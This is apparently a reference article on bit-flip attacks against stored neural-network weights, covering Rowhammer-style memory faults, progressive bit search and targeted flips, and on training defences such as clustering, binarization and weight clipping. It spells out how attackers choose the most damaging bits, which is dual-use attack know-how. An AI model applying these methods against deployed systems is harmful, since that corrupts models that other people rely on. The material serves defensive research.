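# Training and Fine-Tuning Neural Networks for Bit-Flip Robustness

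## How a flipped bit damages a network and how attackers choose bits

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large number of stored values called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples, after which the weights normally stay fixed. The computer running the network stores them in memory as bits and does not normally check whether the bits have changed since training.

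A bit-flip attack exploits this by deliberately flipping stored bits of the weights to degrade the network or redirect its behaviour. Very few flips can be enough. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 13 of the about 93 million weight bits in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. This cut its accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than random guessing.

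Engineers can protect the memory with extra hardware or integrity checks. They can also train the network, or fine-tune it (train a finished network a little further), so that a flipped bit does less harm. Judging these training-based defences requires some knowledge of how bits flip, what a flip does to a weight, and how an attacker finds the most damaging bits to flip.

### How bits come to flip

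The best-known method of flipping bits is Rowhammer. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. A program that repeatedly reads one row makes charge leak in the neighbouring rows, and some of their bits flip. The attacker needs only an ordinary program on the same machine, but can flip only weak cells. *GPUHammer* (2025) first demonstrated the attack on the memory of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), which many networks run on, and its flips lowered the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%.

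Bits also flip when memory runs on too little voltage. Designers of AI accelerators lower the supply voltage to save energy. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage falls, and that an attacker who can tamper with the voltage can cause the same errors.

The usual remedy is an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits so that a limited number of flipped bits can be found and repaired. On Nvidia's workstation cards the code repairs one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two, and Nvidia recommended switching it on as the main protection against Rowhammer. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) broke that protection. With the code switched off, the researchers produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. On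 an RTX A6000 with the code switched on, they caused a double error about once an hour, which the code could not repair and which forces a reset of the card. They also caused triple errors, which the code silently "repaired" to a wrong value, and showed that an ordinary program could exploit such errors to take over the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points out that on a card that serves a model, a silently miscorrected error is a wrong weight that nobody will find. According to the researchers, a complete fix needs new memory hardware.

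Lin and colleagues demonstrated crashes and a takeover of the machine, but they did not attack a network's weights. Training cannot protect a network from an intruder who controls the computer and can rewrite the whole model. However, their result casts doubt on the assumption that error-correcting memory will catch every flip. This is one reason to make the weights themselves robust, which would limit the harm from the flips that get through.

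### What a flip does to a stored weight

The damage depends first on the number format. Networks commonly use 32-bit floating point, which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent, and 23 bits give the mantissa, the digits multiplied by the power of two. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of 0.15625, or 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping one of the mantissa bits changes the number in the sixth decimal place, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵.

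The second result is extreme but typical. Setting the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. That bit is 0 in every weight with magnitude below 2, and most trained weights are far smaller than that. In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weight of 0.002, which becomes 6.8 × 10³⁵.

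To measure how common such weak points are, Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers, testing every bit in the small models and a sample in the large ones, and recorded the accuracy after each flip. In a typical model, 40% to 50% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip lowered accuracy by more than 10% relative to the clean model. Pranto and colleagues call such a weight an erratic parameter. The share is near one half because most of these networks pass each layer's output through a function that sets negative values to zero, so a weight that jumps to a huge negative value often does little damage. In a small digit classifier, the share rose from 50% to 99% when Hong and colleagues replaced that function with one that lets negative values through.

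Deployed networks often use a coarser format, INT8, which stores each weight as an 8-bit integer. Converting weights to such a format is known as quantization. A real-valued scale s, shared by a whole layer or by one channel of it, turns the integers back into approximate real values. In the common symmetric version the scale comes from the largest weight:

s = max|W| / 127, and each weight w becomes the integer q = round(w / s).

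The eight bits b₇ … b₀ encode q in two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, in which the top bit counts negatively:

q = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀.

Flipping b₇, the sign bit, therefore always changes the integer by 128. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.5. The scale is 0.5/127, about 0.0039, and a sign-bit flip moves a weight by 128 × 0.0039, or about 0.50. A weight of 0.02 in that layer becomes the integer 5, and flips in its different bits have these effects:

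| Flipped bit | Stored integer | Distance moved | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₇ (sign) | 5 → −123 | 0.504 | −0.484 |
| b₆ | 5 → 69 | 0.252 | 0.272 |
| b₄ | 5 → 21 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| b₀ | 5 → 4 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

The third column gives the flip step, which is how far a weight's real value moves when a given bit flips, regardless of the weight's value. The layer's largest weight, 0.5, is stored as the integer 127, and flipping its sign bit gives the integer −1, so the real value again moves by 0.504. This change is very large relative to a small weight, but it is bounded, whereas floating point has no comparable limit on the damage. Quantizing or binarizing the weights (cutting each to a single bit) reduced the share of erratic parameters in Hong and colleagues' digit classifiers from about 50% to between 1% and 2%.

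The sign-bit step equals 128/127 of the largest weight in the layer, so a single outlying weight sets the step for all the others. A defence can therefore shrink the step by reducing outliers. If every other weight in the example stayed below 0.1, pulling the one outlier in to 0.1 would shrink the step fivefold. Using fewer bits does not shrink the step. With 4-bit integers, the sign bit is worth 8 and the scale is max|W|/7, so flipping the sign bit moves a weight by 8/7 of the largest weight. This is consistent with the results of Rakin and colleagues, who attacked the same networks at 8, 6 and 4 bits and found no clear relation between bit width and the number of flips needed.

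### Sensitivity: gradient times flip step

Two weights in the same layer have the same sign-bit step, yet one flip may ruin the network while the other changes nothing. The difference lies in the gradient. Training works by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and the gradient of a weight is the slope of the loss as that weight changes. Over a short distance the change in the loss is roughly slope times distance. Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, accordingly define the sensitivity of weight i as

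dᵢ = |∂L/∂wᵢ| × Δ,

where L is the loss and Δ is the flip step, here that of the sign bit. With a gradient of 0.02 and the step of 0.504 from the example, the estimated damage is about 0.010.

Since sensitivity is the product of Δ and the gradient, training can lower it by reducing either one. Keeping a layer's weights in a narrow range shrinks Δ for every weight at once. A penalty on large gradients can focus on the weights where they are largest. Gradients depend partly on the data, because a weight's gradient grows with the size of the input it multiplies. In language models, a few internal channels, known as activation outliers, carry far larger values than the rest, so the weights that multiply those values tend to have larger gradients.

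Some weights in a network are far more sensitive to bit flips than others. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rahaman and Bhunia found that the most sensitive weight had a score at least 10,000 times that of a typical one. The top 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of the total estimated damage from sign-bit flips. To check these estimates, they flipped sign bits one at a time. Flips in the 1,000 top-ranked weights raised the loss by 0.0069 each on average, and flips in the worst 100 they found raised it by 0.031. Flips in 1,000 randomly chosen weights caused no measurable change.

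The formula is useful for ranking weights, but it is a linear estimate and can be inaccurate when a flip moves a weight by half the layer's range. A better approximation adds a second term, half the curvature of the loss times the square of the step. Where the loss curves sharply, flipping a bit can do harm even if the weight has almost no gradient. Flattening the loss surface is meant to reduce this second term. A defence can also lower the estimated sensitivity without making flips less harmful, so only a test with real flips can show whether it reduces the damage.

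### Progressive bit search

An attacker with a budget of a few flips has to find good ones among tens of millions of bits. Trying every combination is hopeless. The standard method is progressive bit search (PBS), which Rakin, He and Fan introduced with their 2019 attack. It is a greedy search, meaning that it takes the best available flip at each step and never plans ahead:

1. The attacker runs a small batch of inputs through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit. By the chain rule this is the weight's gradient times the bit's flip step, so the ranking is in effect a ranking by sensitivity.
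2. In each layer the attacker takes the top-ranked bit, flips it on trial, measures the actual loss, and restores the bit.
3. The attacker compares the layers and makes the most harmful of these flips permanent.
4. The search starts again on the damaged network, with new gradients, until accuracy reaches the goal.

The gradient estimate is crude, and the trial flips in the second step correct for that. The fourth step recomputes the gradients because each flip changes how much damage the next one can do. The batch was small, with 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. The attacker did not need labels for these images because the search treated the clean network's outputs as the correct answers.

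The usual measure of such an attack is the flip count, the number of bits it must flip to reach a stated goal. With INT8 weights on ImageNet, the median flip count for driving accuracy below 0.2% was 17 for AlexNet, 13 for ResNet-18, and 11 for both ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, so the larger networks were no safer. The location of the flips mattered in at least one case, a VGG-16 classifier on CIFAR-10. Flipping 20 bits in only the first layer reduced accuracy to chance, while flipping 20 in only the last layer left it at 84.6%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that noise injected early grows as it passes through later layers, but say this explanation may be too simple for other architectures.

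Flip counts vary a good deal between runs. For one 8-bit ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, five runs that differed only in the sampled images took 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips, so a defence that appears to double the count in a single run may have done nothing. Counts from different papers are also hard to compare directly because researchers set up the search differently. Rahaman and Bhunia try 50 candidate bits per step and count a model as broken once its accuracy falls below 90%, a much higher threshold than chance level. A PBS flip count shows that an attacker can succeed with that many flips, but the search is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest damaging set of bits, so a better attack may need fewer. Stutz and colleagues built a different gradient-based attack and report that it is more effective and more efficient than PBS.

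### Sending chosen inputs to a wrong class

An attacker may want to cause specific misclassifications rather than break the whole network. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) introduces a targeted bit-flip attack that keeps the greedy search but changes its objective. Each flip is now chosen to bring the network closer to assigning selected inputs to a class of the attacker's choice, rather than to raise the overall loss. The attack has three versions. The first sends inputs of every class to the target class. The second redirects inputs from a single source class and ignores the effect on other classes. The third, the stealthy version, also redirects a single class but adds a second term to the objective that rewards correct answers on all the other classes.

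On ImageNet, flipping 27 bits in a ResNet-18 made it label every image of a hen as a goose, while it still classified 59.35% of the other images correctly. The same architecture normally reaches just under 70%, so the drop was detectable, but an operator watching only for a collapse in accuracy would have missed it. Researchers therefore report the attack's success rate, the share of source-class images classified as the target class, alongside accuracy. A defence tested only against attacks on overall accuracy may be weak against targeted attacks, because the bits that most affect one class may differ from those that most affect average accuracy.

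### Random errors and chosen flips

Random memory faults are a separate problem from attacks and need a separate test. The usual model flips every stored bit independently with the same probability p, called the bit error rate. Tests of attacks instead cap the number of flips, such as 320 for the entire network in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, and let the attacker choose the most damaging flips its search can find.

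A bit error rate of 1% would cause over 900,000 flips in ResNet-18, whereas PBS needs only 13. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits of the INT8 ResNet-18, ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The sensitive tail explains most of this difference in damage per flip. Only one weight in a hundred belongs to the tail, and only one bit in eight is a sign bit, so about one random flip in 800 hits the sign bit of a tail weight. Random errors therefore test whether a network tolerates many mostly harmless flips, while an attack targets its few weakest points.

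The comparison holds only for quantized weights. In a floating-point ResNet-18, a single flip in the top exponent bit of a randomly picked weight made the network malfunction. Random errors can also come from an attack, since an attacker who lowers the voltage causes errors but cannot choose which bits flip. A network may need robustness to both random and targeted flips, and good results on one test are not by themselves evidence about the other.

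### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradients that PBS uses requires knowing the weights. Most studies therefore assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and every weight and has a small sample of input data, but not the training data or the training settings. Rakin and colleagues defend this assumption in *T-BFA* by pointing to side-channel attacks, which recover details of a model from traces such as timing or memory access. The assumption is also useful for testing defences, because a defence that holds against this attacker should hold against one who knows less.

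An attacker's lack of knowledge about the model was never much of a safeguard for floating-point networks. Hong and colleagues showed in 2019 that a Rowhammer attacker with no information about the model could cause accuracy losses of up to 99%. Quantization seemed to prevent such attacks, since blind flips in INT8 weights do so little damage. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that works on quantized models even though the attacker knows only the architecture and has no weights, gradients or data. On ten quantized models, four of them large language models, the attack reduced every model to chance level in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run took no more than 24 flips. Those figures assume that the attacker can place flips in the intended parts of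 memory. On a real machine, the median attack still reduced all four language models to chance level.

The attack works because quantized models keep a few small groups of values in wide formats to preserve accuracy. Examples are the biases of image classifiers (constants added to each channel's output) and the normalization weights of language models. A bit flip can change these values far more than it can change an INT8 weight. In six image classifiers, the squared change in the outputs was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a random flip in a typical group of biases as for one in a typical group of INT8 weights. Training that reshapes only the INT8 weights leaves these values as exposed as before, and a PBS test that searches only the INT8 weights will miss this weakness, however much the attacker knows.

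## Clustering or binarizing the weights

*Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposed two of the first training methods meant to make progressive bit search harder. Much of the team had also worked on that attack, which broke an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 13 flips a year earlier. Piecewise clustering adds a penalty that pulls each layer's weights towards two values, one positive and one negative. Binarization-aware training allows only two values.

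Their main result is that an attacker needed 19.3 times as many bit flips to break a ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many to break a VGG-11. The first author's dissertation, *Efficient and Secure Deep Learning Inference System* (He, 2020), reports the full experiments and shows that both figures came from binarization, while clustering roughly doubled the number of flips needed.

### Which weights the attack changes

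The defences came from observing how the attack changes weights. Zhezhi He ran progressive bit search five times each on an 8-bit ResNet-20 and an 8-bit VGG-11, both trained on CIFAR-10, and plotted every attacked weight before and after its flip. Most of the weights were close to zero before the flip and large after it. In a sample log from elliothe's *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, the code repository for the attack and its defences, the second flip in a ResNet-18 changed a stored −1 to 127, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.5% to 59.8%.

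Most flips fell in the front layers. As the flips added up, the damaged network put almost every test image into a single class. That class depended heavily on the images the attacker had sampled.

He and colleagues concluded that a network without near-zero weights should be harder to attack, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In INT8, flipping the sign bit changes any weight in a layer by the same amount, so the format itself does not make small weights better targets than large ones. Small weights are also the most common in an ordinary trained layer, so a search that ignored size would still pick them most of the time. Because the plots show only the attacked weights, they do not establish whether the search favours small ones.

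### The clustering penalty

Ordinary training minimizes the loss L. Piecewise clustering minimizes the loss plus a penalty:

L + λ · Σₗ ( ‖Wₗ⁺ − E(Wₗ⁺)‖₂ + ‖Wₗ⁻ − E(Wₗ⁻)‖₂ )

Here Wₗ⁺ stands for the positive weights of layer l and Wₗ⁻ for the negative ones. E(·) is the mean of a group, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares. The sum runs over all layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only when, within each layer, all the positive weights are equal and all the negative weights are equal.

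The penalty pulls each weight toward its group's mean, with a strength proportional to its distance from that mean. Suppose the positive weights in a layer are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.14, so the penalty pushes 0.02 up, away from zero, and pulls 0.30 down. More common penalties, such as weight decay, would shrink all three. After training with the clustering penalty, a histogram of the layer's weights has two peaks, one on each side of zero, instead of the usual single peak at zero.

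The dissertation attributes the benefit to the loss of near-zero weights. The penalty also pulls in outliers, which reduces the change a bit flip causes throughout the layer. If every weight in a layer were exactly +m or −m, INT8 would store them as 127 and −127, and a sign-bit flip would turn these into −1 and 1. Each flip would therefore only reduce one weight to nearly zero, whereas in an ordinary layer a flip can turn a near-zero weight into a large one.

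Real training stops well short of the extreme case, because a strong penalty costs accuracy.

### Training with two-valued weights

Engineers originally used binarization to compress networks. During training, the computer keeps an ordinary floating-point copy w of each weight, but it calculates the network's output with a binary version:

w_b = E(|Wₗ|) · sgn(w)

The sign function sgn(w) is +1 or −1, and E(|Wₗ|) is the average magnitude of the layer's weights. A layer with the weights 0.30, −0.05, 0.02 and −0.11 has an average magnitude of 0.12, so the network uses 0.12, −0.12, 0.12 and −0.12 in their place.

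The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its gradient can't be used to update the weights. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, applies the gradient for the binarized weight w_b directly to the real-valued weight w. After training, memory has to hold only one bit per weight and one shared magnitude per layer.

An attacker who flips the bit that stores a binarized weight turns 0.12 into −0.12, a change of 0.24. The size of the change now depends on the layer's average magnitude instead of its largest weight. If a layer with a largest weight of 0.5 had an average magnitude of 0.1, binarizing it would reduce the change from 0.504 to 0.2.

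Zhezhi He also points out that binarization-aware training itself flips many bits. A binary weight changes sign whenever an update moves its floating-point copy across zero. In a binarized ResNet-20, each update flipped around 300 weights even when the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, was only 0.001. The network therefore has to learn to work while its bits keep changing. This is a plausible reason for its robustness, but the flips in training affect weights whose copies are near zero, and an attacker may well choose others.

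The experiments did not distinguish between these explanations. Step size alone is not enough to predict which defence is stronger. A flip moves a weight by m in a perfectly clustered layer, though clustered layers keep some spread in practice, and by 2m in a binarized layer. Yet binarized networks were far harder to break.

### The original results

The tests used CIFAR-10 and two classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-11, which have about 2 million and 78 million weight bits respectively at 8 bits per weight. The attacker had 256 training images and ran progressive bit search until test accuracy fell below 11%, just above the chance level of 10%. Each flip count is the mean of five runs. All the networks, including the undefended ones, were trained with quantization.

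| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Flips needed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit, undefended | 91.84% | 28.0 | |
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit, clustered (λ = 0.001) | 90.02% | 58.8 | 2.1× |
| ResNet-20 | Binarized | 88.36% | 541.2 | 19.3× |
| VGG-11 | 8-bit, undefended | 90.01% | 16.4 | |
| VGG-11 | 8-bit, clustered (λ = 0.0005) | 89.05% | 29.8 | 1.8× |
| VGG-11 | Binarized | 88.00% | 7,874 | 480.1× |

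The gains from binarization are far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 50 flips for the binarized ResNet-20 and about 430 for the binarized VGG-11. Lower precision in general does not explain the gains either. Going from 8 bits to 4 raised the undefended flip count from 28 to 40.8 on ResNet-20 and from 16.4 to 49.3 on VGG-11, while only binarization brought it into the hundreds or thousands.

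The evidence for clustering is weaker. On ResNet-20, a λ of 0.001 raised the flip count at 8, 6 and 4 bits, by factors between 1.7 and 2.6. At 8 bits, strengthening the penalty to a λ of 0.005 lowered the count from 58.8 to 43.5 and reduced accuracy by more than four further points. On VGG-11, clustering raised or lowered the count depending on the settings. At 6 bits, a λ of 0.0005 made the network easier to break, cutting the count from 20.6 to 11.4. The clustered VGG-11 with the highest count, a 4-bit version, took 82.6 flips to break and had a clean accuracy of 86.94%, and the binarized network was better on both measures.

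The 480-fold figure is also partly due to a weak baseline. In the runs behind the plots of attacked weights, Zhezhi He quantized the networks only after training. The attack then needed an average of 56.6 flips on the undefended VGG-11 and 11.2 on the undefended ResNet-20. Against those baselines, binarization would have increased the number of flips needed about 139-fold on VGG-11 and 48-fold on ResNet-20.

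Size accounts for much of the difference in flips between the two binarized networks. The 541 flips are about 0.2% of ResNet-20's weights, while the 7,874 flips are about 0.08% of VGG-11's, so VGG-11 was easier to break relative to its size. Still, making several thousand flips is a real obstacle for an attacker. The dissertation argues that a Rowhammer attack of that length might give the operating system time to detect it through an integrity check.

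Two other defenses failed on the same ResNet-20. The first used a lasso penalty, which grows with the absolute size of every weight, to shrink most weights to nearly zero. This was meant to leave the attacker fewer useful targets, but the flip count fell from 28 to 6.8, probably because the network depended more on the few remaining weights. The second defense trained the network on the attack's own flips. Its flip count was 9.6, which made Zhezhi He doubt that such training could ever cover all the damaging combinations.

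### Later attacks on both defences

In the same year, Rakin and colleagues turned their targeted attack, T-BFA, on the two defences. They reused the trained networks from the original experiments, and the clean accuracies identify the model in this test as ResNet-20. The average flip counts were:

| Attacker's goal | 8-bit, undefended | 8-bit, clustered | Binarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every input to one class | 5.2 | 5.6 | 35.5 |
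| Send one class to another | 4.4 | 3.0 | 17 |
| The same, stealthily | 3.6 | 8.6 | 16 |

Neither defence stopped the attack. The stealthy version still redirected 97.8% of the chosen images in the clustered network and 98.4% in the binarized one, and the other two versions redirected all of them. Rakin and colleagues report that the attack needed about 2 times as many flips against clustering and 5 times as many against binarization, which fits the stealthy version. For the other two versions, clustering left the number of flips almost unchanged or slightly reduced it. Binarization increased the number in every case, by a factor of roughly 4 to 7, but even the highest count was only about 36 flips, which Rakin and colleagues consider practical on real hardware.

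Clustering did better in the tests in *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021). The paper's attack makes a network misclassify one chosen image while affecting its predictions on other images as little as possible. It treats each bit of the last-layer weights for the two classes involved as an unknown, 0 or 1, and solves for all of them together under a cap on the number of flips, rather than searching greedily.

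On an 8-bit ResNet for CIFAR-10, this attack needed an average of 5.57 flips without a defence and 18.93 with clustering. T-BFA, adapted to the same task, needed 9.91 and 45.51. The increases were larger on ImageNet, from 7.37 to 51.11 for this attack and from 24.57 to 273.56 for T-BFA. With clustering, the attacks needed about 3 to 11 times as many flips, but Bai and colleagues' own attack still succeeded on all 1,000 images they tried.

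Different penalty strengths may explain part of the disagreement. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001. The clustered network in the T-BFA test probably had a weaker penalty, because its clean accuracy of 91.29% was the same as that of the original ResNet-20 with a λ of 0.0005.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes a more recent attack based on the opposite assumption about which weights matter. The attack flips the signs of the largest weights in the early layers, at most one in each convolution filter (a small grid of weights that detects one visual pattern), and needs no images or gradients. Targeting large weights makes sense for floating-point networks, where a sign flip changes a weight by twice its magnitude. Two such flips cut the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 99.8%.

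Galil and colleagues focus on attacks of about ten bit flips or fewer, and they report that their sign-flip attack also works against binarized weights. A binarized weight stores only its sign, so flipping its bit reverses the sign. Binarization limits how much the weight changes, but a reversed sign in an early filter can still corrupt everything computed from that filter's output.

### Why the gain fell from 480-fold to 5-fold

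Part of the drop from a 480-fold gain to a 5-fold gain comes from the change of network, from VGG-11 to ResNet-20. The original gain for ResNet-20 was 19.3-fold, so the drop left to explain is from about 19-fold to between 4-fold and 7-fold.

The attacker's goal explains much of that. Progressive bit search, which flips bits only to raise the overall loss, took 541 flips to reduce the binarized ResNet-20 to chance accuracy. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a network that puts every image in the same class also scores 10%. T-BFA produced this result with 35.5 flips on a binarized ResNet-20 of almost the same clean accuracy. The dissertation's plots of the damaged networks' outputs show that progressive bit search also tended to end with the network putting every image in one class.

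Aiming the attack at one class from the start cut the number of flips needed about fivefold on the undefended network, from 28 to 5.2, and about fifteenfold on the binarized one. Most of the 541 flips had been attributed to the defence but were due to an inefficient search.

The two attacks also target different layers. Progressive bit search mostly flipped bits in the front layers, where the errors have to build up as they pass through the network. In the ResNet-20 and VGG-11 that Rakin and colleagues examined, over 90% of the flips that sent every input to one class were in the last layer, as were all the flips of the stealthy attack. The last layer computes a score for each class, so a flip there can raise the target class's score directly. In ResNet-20, that layer has only 64 weights per class. Binarizing it leaves the attacker just 64 bits for the target class, but each one affects the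 score directly, however robust the earlier layers are.

When Rakin and colleagues prevented all bit flips in the last layer, the three versions of the attack still succeeded, each with fewer than 30 additional flips.

A flip count is only an upper limit on the number of flips an attacker needs. A defence's gain is the ratio of two such limits, so a better attack can raise or lower it. The gain from binarization fell under T-BFA, while the gain from clustering rose in tests by Bai and colleagues. Gains from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking defences. A 2026 re-test of clustering instead tested it and other defences under the same attack.

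### The cost in accuracy

Binarization lowered clean accuracy by about 3.5 points for ResNet-20 and about 2 for VGG-11. Clustering seemed to reduce accuracy less in the CIFAR-10 tests by Bai and colleagues, where it fell from 92.16% to 91.01%. On ImageNet, however, accuracy fell from 69.50% to 63.62%, a large loss for a model that may never be attacked.

Bai and colleagues also tried doubling the width of the network without clustering. This raised clean accuracy to 94.29% on CIFAR-10 and 71.35% on ImageNet. It added very little protection, since the number of flips their attack needed rose only from 5.57 to 8.79 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.37 to 8.48 on ImageNet.

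A later design, RA-BNN ("robust and accurate binary neural network"), binarizes both the weights and the values passed between layers, and widens the layers to recover the lost accuracy. On ImageNet it reached 60.9% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a plain binary network. After 5,000 bit flips its accuracy was still 37.1%, while the plain network's had dropped to 4.3%.

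## Limiting the range of the weights

Clustering and binarization shrink a layer's largest weights, but they also restrict the values that all the other weights can take. Weight clipping is milder because it only keeps weights from exceeding a set limit and lets them take any value within it. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* for chips that run at too low a voltage. In their extended paper, they also tested it against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

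### The clipping rule

The engineer picks a limit, w_max. At each training step, the computer replaces every weight w with

min(w_max, max(−w_max, w)).

The rule moves any weight outside the limits to the nearer limit and leaves the others unchanged. It adds almost no computation to training.

Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.5 and clipping cuts it to 0.2. The INT8 scale falls from 0.5/127 to 0.2/127, so every sign-bit flip in the layer moves a weight by 0.202 instead of 0.504. A flip that used to turn a weight of 0.02 into −0.484 now turns it into about −0.18.

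A single limit for the whole network affects layers unevenly because some naturally have much larger weights than others. In the network that Stutz and colleagues examined, the first layers and the last had some of the widest ranges, so a global limit constrained them heavily but had little effect on many of the others. Their extended paper therefore adds per-layer clipping. They first train a network without clipping and record the largest weight in each layer. The layer with the widest range gets the full limit w_max, and the others get proportionally smaller limits, but never less than a fifth of w_max. If w_max is 0.25, a layer with half the widest range gets a limit of 0.125, and a layer with a twentieth of the widest range gets the minimum, 0.05.

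Normalization layers rescale the values passing through the network to a standard average and spread, then multiply them by a learned factor that usually starts at 1. Clipping this factor directly would cut it to 0.1 or less, so Stutz and colleagues write it as 1 + a and clip only a.

### The choice of quantization

The method of converting weights to integers also affects robustness, even when it makes no difference to clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues compared five versions of 8-bit quantization without clipping, using SimpleNet, an image classifier with 5.5 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Test error is the share of test images the network misclassifies, and chance level is 90%. The figures with bit errors are averages over 50 random error patterns.

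| Quantization | Test error, no bit errors | Test error, 0.5% bit error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One symmetric range for the whole network | 4.63% | 90.71% |
| One symmetric range per layer | 4.36% | 24.76% |
| Asymmetric range per layer, signed integers | 4.36% | 40.78% |
| The same with unsigned integers | 4.42% | 17.00% |
| The same with rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32% | 11.28% |

The largest gain came from giving each layer its own range, so that a large weight in one layer no longer increases how far a bit flip moves the weights in all the others. An asymmetric range, which runs from the layer's smallest weight to its largest, can reduce this movement further. For weights between −0.1 and 0.3, a symmetric range has to cover −0.3 to 0.3, and a flip in the top bit moves a weight by about 0.3. With an asymmetric range, the same flip moves it by about 0.2.

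With signed integers, however, the asymmetric range made the network less robust. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the sign bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight when the range is asymmetric. The arithmetic gives little support for this explanation. Flipping the top bit of a signed 5 gives −123. In the unsigned version, the same weight is stored as 132, and flipping the top bit gives 4, which also stands for −123. The gap between the two versions may have another cause, such as chance differences between training runs.

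Rounding the weights instead of dropping the fraction, as is common, matters most at low precision. In a 4-bit network with clipping, rounding lowered the test error at a 0.5% bit error rate from 90.36% to 7.71%, while the error without bit flips fell only from 5.81% to 5.29%. Training can compensate for dropping the fraction as long as the stored bits stay intact, but that compensation fails once they flip.

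Stutz and colleagues call the last version in the table robust quantization and combine it with clipping in their main experiments.

### Random errors with and without clipping

At a bit error rate of 1%, about 440,000 of SimpleNet's stored bits flip. A chip that can tolerate this rate can run its memory on about 30% less energy. Clipping made a large difference:

| Clipping limit | Test error, no bit errors | Test error, 1% bit error rate |
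|---|---|---|
| None | 4.32% | 32.05% |
| 0.15 | 4.42% | 13.08% |
| 0.1 | 4.82% | 8.93% |
| 0.05 | 5.44% | 7.18% |
| 0.025 | 7.10% | 8.18% |

A limit of 0.15 removed more than half of the error with almost no drawback. Tighter limits gave more protection until 0.025, where the network could no longer fit the task well and both errors rose. Per-layer clipping with a w_max of 0.2 beat the best global limit on both measures, with errors of 4.84% and 6.48%.

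Clipping also helped two other networks, though the larger one still had a much higher test error than the smaller one. At a bit error rate of 1.5%, clipping at 0.1 cut the test error of a ResNet-20 from 81.25% to 11.23%. For a ResNet-50, which has over four times as many weights as SimpleNet, it cut the error from 90.98% to 36.39%.

### Why smaller weights alone do not help

The arithmetic of the flip step seems to explain these results, but shrinking all the weights in a layer equally would usually not reduce the damage. If every weight shrinks by a factor of 2.5, the scale does too, so the stored integers do not change and a flip is as large relative to the other weights as before. A normalization layer usually rescales the output anyway, so the network makes the same predictions and suffers the same damage.

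Stutz and colleagues confirmed this. At a 1% bit error rate, an unclipped network had a test error of 35.25%, and one clipped at 0.25 had an error of 16.09%. When they scaled the unclipped network's weights down to the range of the clipped one, its error was 35.28%, so the smaller range alone did not help. To reduce the error, clipping must change the weights relative to one another, as it does in the example where only the outlier of 0.5 shrinks.

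Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss that classifiers usually train on, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so training pushes the score of the correct class far above the others. Clipping prevents the network from producing a large score with only a few large weights, so many weights have to contribute.

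Suppose inputs that all equal 1 must contribute 1.0 to a score. Two weights of 0.5 can supply this, as can ten weights of 0.1. A sign-bit flip takes one weight to about zero, which removes half of the contribution if there are two weights and a tenth if there are ten. Consistent with this explanation, fewer weights were zero and more were close to the maximum after clipping.

Stutz and colleagues measured the ratio of the average squared weight to the average squared change caused by bit errors. At a 1% bit error rate, this ratio was about 0.85 without clipping and 1.7 with a clipping limit of 0.1. Clipping therefore roughly halved the squared error relative to the squared weights, which rescaling the weights cannot do.

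To test the role of the loss, they used label smoothing. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 for the correct class, training now asked for 0.9 and divided the remaining 0.1 among the nine other classes. The network no longer needed such large scores, so if the explanation is right, it should spread the work over fewer weights and become less robust. The test errors at a 1% bit error rate were:

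| Clipping limit | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18.00% | 32.49% |
| 0.15 | 13.08% | 29.40% |
| 0.1 | 8.93% | 10.59% |
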